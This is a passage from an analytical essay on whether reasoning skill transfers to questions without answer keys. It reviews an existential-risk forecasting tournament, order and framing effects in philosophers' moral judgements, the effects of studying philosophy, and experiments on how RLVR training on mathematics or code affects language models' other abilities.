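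If forecasting skill carried over to questions that nobody can check yet, we might expect the best forecasters to agree about them. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates:

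| | Experts on the risks | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Chance of human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support of this explanation, participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This resembles judge D, which reasons differently depending on whether a question has an answer key.

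Other explanations are less damaging. A person can expect AI to be harmless in 2024 and deadly in 2070 without contradicting themselves. The format may also have made persuasion difficult. Several participants recalled that the work was tiring, that feedback on their forecasts could take more than a week, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle complicated disagreements.

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

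This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. Thirty-eight questions, several of them about closely related AI benchmarks, measure a person's skill roughly, and noise in a measurement hides its correlation with anything else. The expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the stated views),

where reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects something real. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and a view is 0.3, and that the two reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. The expected observed correlation is then 0.18. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a study of this size would fail to find a significant correlation about one time in three. These reliabilities are invented, but the real ones would have to be high for a result near zero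 to mean much.

Even if the most accurate forecasters had also been the most worried about AI, that would not show who is right about 2100. The resolved questions included four on AI progress, among them whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on these questions, and would probably also have been more worried about AI. The correlation between accuracy and worry could then come entirely from a belief about the speed of progress. That belief was right for those years, but it doesn't settle whether fast progress ends in disaster.

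The choice of questions affects who looks skilled. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but experts did so by more. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but a tournament with more questions on AI or on green technology would have favoured one of them.

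Short-run success can also reinforce habits that are dangerous in the long run. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. If applied to human extinction, the same rule would be right every year until extinction occurred, when nobody would be left to correct it.

Selection is also a problem. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, part of the difference between the groups reflects who takes part in such a tournament, and scoring the forecasts would not make that part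 evidence about the risks.

When more questions resolve in 2030, the institute can check whether people who were accurate over two years are also accurate over eight. This would show how quickly skill fades as the horizon lengthens, but drawing conclusions about 2100 would still require extrapolation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. The tournament tried one by scoring participants on how well they predicted each other's views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But this proxy tests social insight, and it tests judgement about extinction only if the other participants are roughly right.

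Some of the long-run estimates may also depend on how the question is presented. In a survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the risks or were used to probabilities. Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether moral philosophers' answers depend on how questions are presented.

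### Philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases

Philosophers often test a moral theory against people's intuitions about an imaginary case. In the early 2000s, some of them began to collect these intuitions in experiments, mostly from people with no training in philosophy, and found that they were affected by irrelevant factors such as the order of the cases. The most popular reply, the *expertise defence*, is that professional philosophers may be less easily swayed, and that nobody would judge mathematics by the errors of people who never studied it. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be different from other people's and also better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors.

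In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Some dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In "Switch" you divert the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person. In "Push" you shove someone into its path. Most people find pushing worse. Another pair compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and another compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

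The order of the scenarios affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), one measure of philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases varied between 54% and 73% depending on the order, and between 50% and 75% for those with doctorates in ethics. The order even affected whether philosophers endorsed the *doctrine of double effect*, the general principle that, roughly, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

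*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment with a better chance of detecting an effect of expertise. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Instead of Push, some participants saw "Drop", in which you pull a lever that drops the person into the vehicle's path.

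Across all participants, Switch scored 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) when it came first, and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop. Of the people who saw Switch first, 24% rated it the same as Push, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. The study found no evidence that order affected philosophers less. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases they saw the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%, though the difference in order effect between these two groups could be due to chance.

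The experiment also tested *framing*, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and another would have a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but would otherwise save nobody. Both would save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The table combines this case with a similar one about a nuclear accident, and counts only the first such case each person saw.

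| Chose the gamble | Told how many would be saved | Told how many would die |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Others with graduate degrees | 43% | 83% |

The wording therefore changed philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other people's by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was no smaller among people who were familiar with such effects or claimed to be experts on them. People in the reflection condition took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but this did not reduce the effect either. Strategists may be no less susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this framing effect than college students were.

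Some framing effects may be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" could mean at least 600. On that reading, the certain option is better when the outcomes are described as people saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect in the second case people saw, but answers there moved towards an even split. They also think experts would have known what the numbers were supposed to mean.

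At least one finding of bias among philosophers has failed to replicate. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported an *actor-observer bias*, a tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether one imagines doing it or watching someone else do it. Philosophers and other people showed biases of similar size but in opposite directions, which is hard to explain. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a larger experiment that found no such effect in either group, in line with another failed replication.

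That experiment also contains some of the best evidence for the expertise defence. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases, using a different case for each. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making noises that will draw it towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Laypeople agreed more that Carl should do this when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording had no significant effect on philosophers. Philosophers did show bias on the experiment's version of the disease problem, and across all five cases they were less biased than laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

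One significant effect and one non-significant effect can easily differ by chance, and Wiegmann has acknowledged that correcting for the testing of several biases would make the laypeople's result on the shark case non-significant too. Horvath and Wiegmann themselves call the advantage "cold comfort" for the defence, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers escape. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, however, suggests that a more precise account of what philosophers are experts in can partly vindicate their reliance on intuition.

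### Unstable verdicts and good arguments

Some order effects might come from learning. Someone who judges Switch after Push has just been thinking about killing one person to save five, and may sensibly become stricter. If so, people should agree more once they have seen both cases, whatever the order. The question about double effect roughly tests this, because people answered it after both cases. Their answers still depended on the order in the 2012 study but not in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Considered principles may therefore be more stable than verdicts on cases. But learning is unlikely to explain the unstable verdicts, since 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, and order affected them no less than it affected the others.

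Whatever its cause, the instability is a problem for arguments that use these verdicts as premises. A philosopher might reason flawlessly from "pushing is much worse than switching" to a theory that explains why, but accept the premise because of the order in which the cases appeared. Skill at building theories could even spread the error to general principles. In the 2015 experiment, seeing Push instead of Drop noticeably changed philosophers' answers about whether it is worse to harm someone face to face, but had no detectable effect on other participants' answers, perhaps because philosophers try harder to make their principles fit their verdicts. On double effect, though, the choice of case affected the other participants more clearly than it did philosophers.

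Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that philosophers' judgements might be too unstable to serve as secure grounds for theories. This is a reason to distrust their quick verdicts on cases, but the experiments did not test the quality of their arguments. Participants only gave a number or picked an option, whereas much of philosophers' work involves finding flaws in arguments, replying to objections and revising views over several months. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that philosophers who have written extensively on the trolley problem would reverse their views if the cases came in a different order.

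Some evidence suggests that philosophers are good at those other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn that found philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. A person could easily have this skill and still be prone to framing effects. A judge in the sense used here most needs the skill when an argument's premises are explicit, and most needs stable intuitions when deciding whether to accept a premise that nothing else supports.

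Order effects are also among the easier faults to correct when expert ratings are used in place of an answer key. If each expert sees the arguments in a different random order, the effects largely cancel out in the average. A bias that stays with a person is harder to correct. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility (2011)* reports that personality was related to judgements about free will even among experts in that debate. If philosophy attracts more people of one temperament than another, averaging many philosophers' ratings will not remove the bias, however consistent each philosopher is.

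### What studying philosophy adds

Philosophers may reason well because philosophy taught them to, or because the subject attracts people who already reason well. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) tried to separate these explanations using records of 649,511 American undergraduates at 804 institutions. The students, 4,843 of whom majored in philosophy, had answered surveys at the beginning of their first year and the end of their last.

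Students who majored in philosophy already differed considerably from other students when they entered university. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the university entrance test, had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Those who reported more curiosity and intellectual rigour as freshmen were also more likely to choose it. An earlier review by Prinzing and Vazquez, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, had found no evidence that studying philosophy caused the differences between philosophers and others. For example, students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course were already far better than average at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

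The new analysis therefore compared students who had started out at a similar level. It adjusted scores on two graduate admission tests, the GRE and the law school test (LSAT), for SAT scores. It also adjusted students' descriptions of their own habits of mind and open-mindedness for their answers as freshmen. The effect is in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Advantage of philosophy majors | Rank among majors |
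|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal reasoning | 0.48 (33 points) | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 (2 points) | 1st of 57 |
| GRE, mathematics | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-reported habits of mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The effects on the GRE and LSAT look larger than they are. A 33-point gain on the GRE equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points, which is much less than the spread among all GRE takers. Prinzing and Vazquez probably measured the gains against the variation among students with similar SAT scores. Measured against the variation among all test-takers, the advantage would be closer to 0.3 standard deviations on the GRE and 0.2 on the LSAT.

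Starting scores also can't capture every difference between students. The SAT had no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, so students with a talent for logic could have chosen philosophy and later done well on the LSAT even if the major didn't improve their logic. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as other students to take the LSAT, and students who have planned on law school for years may prepare harder for it. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign, however, that only the strongest philosophy students took the tests. Philosophy teachers praise students for questioning assumptions, so their students may learn to report such habits of mind whether or not they have them.

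Even so, only a fairly specific kind of selection would explain why philosophy majors gained in verbal and logical reasoning but not in mathematics. The pattern is easier to explain if students improve at what they practise in their subject, as Lehman and colleagues found for graduate students. Formal instruction in logic may not be enough to improve reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which 40 hours of lectures on logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known card puzzle that tests reasoning about "if" statements.

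As in the argument-mapping seminar, the people in these studies practiced on questions without an answer key and were tested on questions with one. A similar survey could test for transfer in the opposite direction by measuring whether mathematics or physics students finish their degrees better at judging ethical arguments than students of other subjects who began with similar scores.

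## Experiments on training models with checked answers in mathematics and code

Since 2025, many teams have trained copies of the same language model in different ways and given them the same tests to find out how RLVR on mathematics or code affects a model's other abilities. Nearly all of these tests have answer keys, so the experiments mostly measure transfer to verifiable problems in other subjects. Yin and colleagues also tested models on open-ended requests, which are closer to unverifiable problems.

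### Learning from answers or from examples

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other areas. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size and training data.

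The team therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. It has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All the copies trained on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by RLVR. Two others imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, one with that model's long "thinking" before the answer and one without it. The table shows average scores. "Other reasoning" covers code, science, planning and medical exam questions, while "non-reasoning" covers conversation about a passage, following instructions, spotting invented facts and common sense about time.

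| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |

RLVR raised the non-reasoning average by 7.5 points, whereas imitation lowered it by 24.6 or 16.7.

Huan and colleagues attribute this to RLVR changing the model less than imitation does. RLVR reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so it mostly adjusts what the model already tends to write. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording, including habits unrelated to getting the answer right. When asked to write a resignation email, the RLVR model produced only 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The model that had imitated long thinking produced 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively",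 which are useful when checking a calculation but out of place in an email.

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines this explanation by attributing good transfer to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own responses. Supervised training can also transfer well if it is on-policy. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) similarly found that, for models that act through software tools, reinforcement learning in one software environment interfered less with performance in others than imitation did.

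This explains why RLVR does little damage, but not why it improves conversation. About 60% of that improvement, as measured by the non-reasoning average, came from a single test of questions about a passage, on which RLVR raised the base model's score from 10.0 to 28.2. A score of 10.0 from a model this capable suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues on essentially the same problems and got similar averages. RLVR raised the average on the same four non-reasoning tests by 10.5 points, but all of the gain came from the passage test, where the score rose from 11.8 to 53.6. The average of the other three stayed at 50.7. On a planning test, Huan and colleagues reported 10.7 for the base model and 65.4 for the RLVR model, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues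 reported 54.3 for the same base model. Most of the apparent gain in planning therefore probably reflects how the researchers ran the test.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B, which was already an assistant. Several effects went in opposite directions in the two models.

| Test | Qwen, before and after RLVR | Gemma, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
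| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Gemma's score on a standard mathematics test rose by only 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen, so it had less improvement to transfer. But that doesn't explain why Gemma got better at using tools while Qwen got worse. Imitation was again more harmful than RLVR overall, but it raised Qwen's science score to 56.1, compared with 47.3 after RLVR.

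### How practice can help one task and harm another

To explain these mixed results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying it out. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RLVR and found that the later solutions relied more on certain strategies. On one programming question, for example, Qwen used three strategies across 16 attempts before training and only one across 16 attempts afterwards.

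Their mathematical model describes how such a preference spreads. Suppose training changes how often the model uses strategy z on a practice question x. On a new question x′, the share of attempts using z becomes proportional to

(old share on x′) × (new share on x / old share on x)^c,

where c measures how similar the two questions look to the model. If c is 0, practice has no effect on the new question.

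Suppose a model has two strategies, calculating and questioning the premises. Before training, it used each half the time on the practice question, and training raises calculating to 90%. On a new question with c = 0.5, the model calculated 30% of the time before training. The formula gives calculating a weight of 0.3 × √1.8, or 0.40, and questioning the premises a weight of 0.7 × √0.2, or 0.31, so the model now calculates in 56% of its attempts. This is positive transfer if the new question needs a calculation, but if the difficulty is a false premise, the model's chance of choosing the right approach has fallen from 70% to 44%.

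The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, and nobody has measured c between mathematics problems and ethical arguments. But it shows that similarity between questions isn't enough to make transfer helpful. An ethical argument could resemble a mathematical proof closely enough to trigger the same strategy but need a different one. This may have happened to the sixth-form students who learned to reject modus tollens.

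### Which subjects help which

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects, but results varied widely. One model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same project gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so they had no gains to transfer.

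Results differed most clearly by type of subject. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on questions about law, medicine, finance and facts in tables. Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code "structured", because solutions follow precise logical steps, and the other subjects "unstructured", because they involve interpretation and incomplete information.

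They then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or other subjects. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in that subject and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at code but got worse at the unstructured subjects. A different starting model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 elsewhere, so the loss isn't inevitable.

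These results are discouraging because ethics has more in common with law than with algebra. But a model this small may do badly on legal questions mainly because it knows little law, which practice at algebra can't teach. Even the copy trained on the other subjects got worse at the unstructured tests, while improving at mathematics. The difference between structured and unstructured reasoning doesn't easily explain that decline, and the training may not have suited those tests.

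Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, divided the problems more finely, into six subjects. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from each subject, and another copy on all 18,000. The table shows accuracy on one test per subject. In the simulation test, the model must work out what a program does without running it. The logic test is a puzzle about matching people to houses and possessions.

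| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0 | 72.6 | 24.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 49.0 |
| Mathematics | 74.6 | 74.4 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 52.0 |
| Code | 65.0 | 84.1 | 32.0 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 52.5 |
| Science | 78.8 | 72.6 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 49.0 |
| Logic | 65.0 | 82.9 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 8.0 | 56.5 |
| Simulation | 72.6 | 79.9 | 32.5 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 57.5 |
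| Tables | 72.2 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| All six | 77.8 | 84.1 | 33.0 | 39.8 | 15.5 | 76.5 |

Training on almost any subject improved mathematics scores. Training on reading tables helped nearly as much as training on mathematics, and training on science helped more. But scores on the logic puzzle stayed at 4.1 after training on mathematics, code, science or tables. Experiments on a model with 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Two other models of that size, trained mainly on mathematics, scored about 1% on a version of the puzzle, while a model trained on all six subjects scored 45%.

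Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the difference comes from the base model's training data. The data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any subject could bring out abilities the model already had. It probably included few such puzzles, so the model had to learn the skill by practising them. They cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. If random rewards can produce a gain, a gain in mathematics after practice on tables is weak evidence that the model learned to reason by practising on tables.

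The pretraining data of base models also includes a great deal of philosophy. On this account, practice on checkable questions might bring out an existing ability to assess ethical arguments, which would make philosophy more like mathematics than like the logic puzzle. But the data also includes plenty of bad philosophy, and without an answer key it would be hard to tell whether the practice had brought out good reasoning or bad.

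The pattern of transfer between subjects varies across studies. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped every other subject it tested, but that training on the others left mathematics about the same or slightly worse. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on only the harder mathematics problems, it did better on competition mathematics than a model trained on the full range, but worse on a fairly easy coding test, where it scored 73.1 and the other model scored 82.3.

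### What carries over

We can't tell from scores alone whether a model has learned a method of reasoning or something less general. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task in which the method is visible. The model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. It is also given an output and must find several inputs that produce it. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output "33" could come from "33", "38", "83" or "88".

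The model can work backwards through the function, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or it can guess whole strings until one fits. If the string has six digits, a wrong guess rules out one of a million possibilities, while working out a single digit rules out nine tenths of them.

After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 90% right on new functions of the same difficulty and used derivation 85% of the time, so it had apparently learned the right method. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder by asking for more answers, using longer strings, doing both, or using functions that change the string's length. In the last three cases, the model used derivation less than half the time and otherwise guessed, often until it ran out of space. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length.

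This resembles judge D's change of method, except that here the change depends on a question's difficulty rather than on whether it has an answer key. A model can follow a sound method throughout a test and still abandon it on other questions. Before the model had begun to analyse the function, Pang and Wang could also predict from its internal activity which method it would use.

Adding practice problems with only one possible answer roughly doubled the use of derivation on the harder tests and greatly improved accuracy. These problems were less similar to the tests than the original ones were, and not clearly harder. They helped because they rewarded derivation more decisively. The mathematical argument behind this also answers an earlier question about RLVR, namely how a reward for the final answer can teach a method at all. If p is the model's chance of eventually answering correctly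 given what it has written so far, then on average training credits each token with

p after the token − p before the token.

Training that grades only the final answer also reinforces the reasoning steps that make a correct answer more likely. A model trained to judge arguments might learn to track a word's meaning through an argument, or to check whether the conclusion matches the scientific consensus. Both steps make it more likely to judge an argument about vaccines correctly, but only the first is likely to help with arguments about ethics.

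Pang and Wang's model also improved at mathematics without training on mathematics problems. Its average score on six tests rose from 35.1 to 39.8 with the mixed problems, and to 35.9 without them. Almost nine tenths of this gain came from solving about nine more problems on three very small tests, so it is less impressive than it looks.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found a larger effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by RLVR, and tested it on very hard mathematics. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Imitation contributed 7 percentage points of the gain, RLVR 6, and an added reward for unusual correct solutions 7.

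*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* also counted the kinds of step in the model's mathematical reasoning. Imitating puzzle solutions increased checking steps from 0.1 to 4.0 per solution. The model also began to try out hypotheses and, occasionally, to back out of dead ends, although ordinary RLVR later made such exploration rarer. These habits are good candidates for Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, because philosophers need them as much as mathematicians do. But solving a problem once in 32 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and ethics has no answer key to check the attempts against.

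The useful effect of imitation here seems to conflict with Huan and colleagues' results. Unlike Huan and colleagues, Maniparambil and colleagues used a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and tested it on hard mathematics rather than conversation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) attributes transfer to reinforcement learning instead. The researchers trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on ordinary mathematics problems. Imitation raised accuracy on one test from 13% to 55%, largely because the model learned to present its answers in the required form, and RLVR then raised it to 65%. Philosophers often use counterexamples, so it would be interesting to test these models on definitions of knowledge or harm, where a computer can't check whether a counterexample succeeds.

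Transfer may also depend on how much a model knows before training. *Playing with Fire* studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model played much better through the kinds of text interface used in training, but not through a new interface that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model that already played better before training also improved on every new interface. If the same holds for arguments, experiments on small models could underestimate how well skills transfer in larger ones.

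The small model did get better at hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi. After practising on 10,000 exercises about what each player could know, it solved 37% of a set of these problems within eight attempts, up from 15%. Further training on the game raised this to 61%. It also learned the combined task of tracking the game and rating moves faster than a model that hadn't done the exercises. Easier later learning is one of the effects that critics of the research on human transfer said psychologists should have looked for.

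*Witness* (2026) trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on 22 games whose rules they had to discover, and both improved at games with rules they hadn't practised. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that practised mathematics while looking up what they needed improved at several other tasks, but models that practised with fixed reference material did worse than the untrained model on a test of searching for information.

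The leading commercial models are probably much larger than most of those in these experiments, and they are trained on many subjects at once. Their developers could run the same comparisons, but training a model on every available subject with checkable answers leaves few new ones for testing it.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues also tested models on tasks without answer keys. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm and number of passes, and varied only the prompts and the reward.

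The prompts came from three collections. One contained competition mathematics problems, such as finding the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd. The second contained questions with known answers from the web, mostly about science and engineering. The third contained chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model. The experiments covered five of the six combinations, leaving out chat with checked answers because chat requests have no answers to check.

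Yin and colleagues tested open-ended ability mainly with two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's responses to 500 user requests with those of an early version of GPT-4. A score of 50 means the two models are about evenly matched. AlpacaEval works similarly but adjusts for response length.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
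|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

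The second row of results is evidence of transfer. A model rewarded only for correct final answers to mathematics problems improved its score from 26.5 to 64.2 on requests that mostly have no single correct answer. This improvement is about 70% of the gain from training on chat with a reward model.

But the gains from checked answers also seem to level off. Training on web questions, which covered many more subjects than mathematics, raised the Arena-Hard score only to 65.9. General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size, had trained on 46 times as many checked questions but scored 65.0. Longer training didn't help much either. The mathematics model's AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after a third of its training and 29.9 at the end, while the chat model's rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period.

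Since RLVR rewards only the final answer, it stops encouraging improvement once the answers are right. But the reward is only part of the explanation, because the choice of prompts also matters. Replacing checked answers with the reward model added 7.8 points on Arena-Hard when training on web questions but only 1.6 when training on mathematics prompts, because solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a reader would care about. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 13.6 points. A reward model seems to need prompts whose answers differ more in these ways.

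Some of the 38-point gain may have come from the model learning to end its responses rather than from better reasoning. Before training, about a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses ran on until they reached the length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3% did. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will do much better in conversation, whether or not it has learned to reason.

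Yin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supports this explanation. The model was already an assistant, so it had less of this behaviour to learn. RLVR on mathematics raised its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8, but its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2. Training with the reward model and chat prompts raised its Arena-Hard score to 45.9. The comparison with Qwen isn't exact, because Llama improved less in mathematics and so had less to transfer. But a developer who wants to improve an existing assistant's judgement should probably expect a result closer to Llama's.

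Transfer from chat to mathematics is in some ways more surprising. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, and the reward model was never given a correct answer, yet the chat model nearly matched the mathematics model on MATH500. The gain came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, which chat training reduced from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%. Better formatting could have added little, because the base model lost only 1.8 percentage points to badly formatted answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts brought the MATH500 score to 76.4, which fits Cheng, Hao and colleagues' view that almost any training can bring out mathematical ability the base model already has.

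For students of philosophy and argument mapping, too, skills learned on questions without an answer key transferred to questions with one. This makes it less obvious that developers should start with checkable questions. The model trained on checked answers still did slightly better on the hardest mathematics, scoring 14.3% on a difficult competition compared with 11.7% for the chat model.

The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with checked answers and then on chat scored by the reward model, it reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. When the order was reversed, the model did about as well on Arena-Hard, but the mathematics stage lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, an example of negative transfer from checkable questions to open-ended ones.

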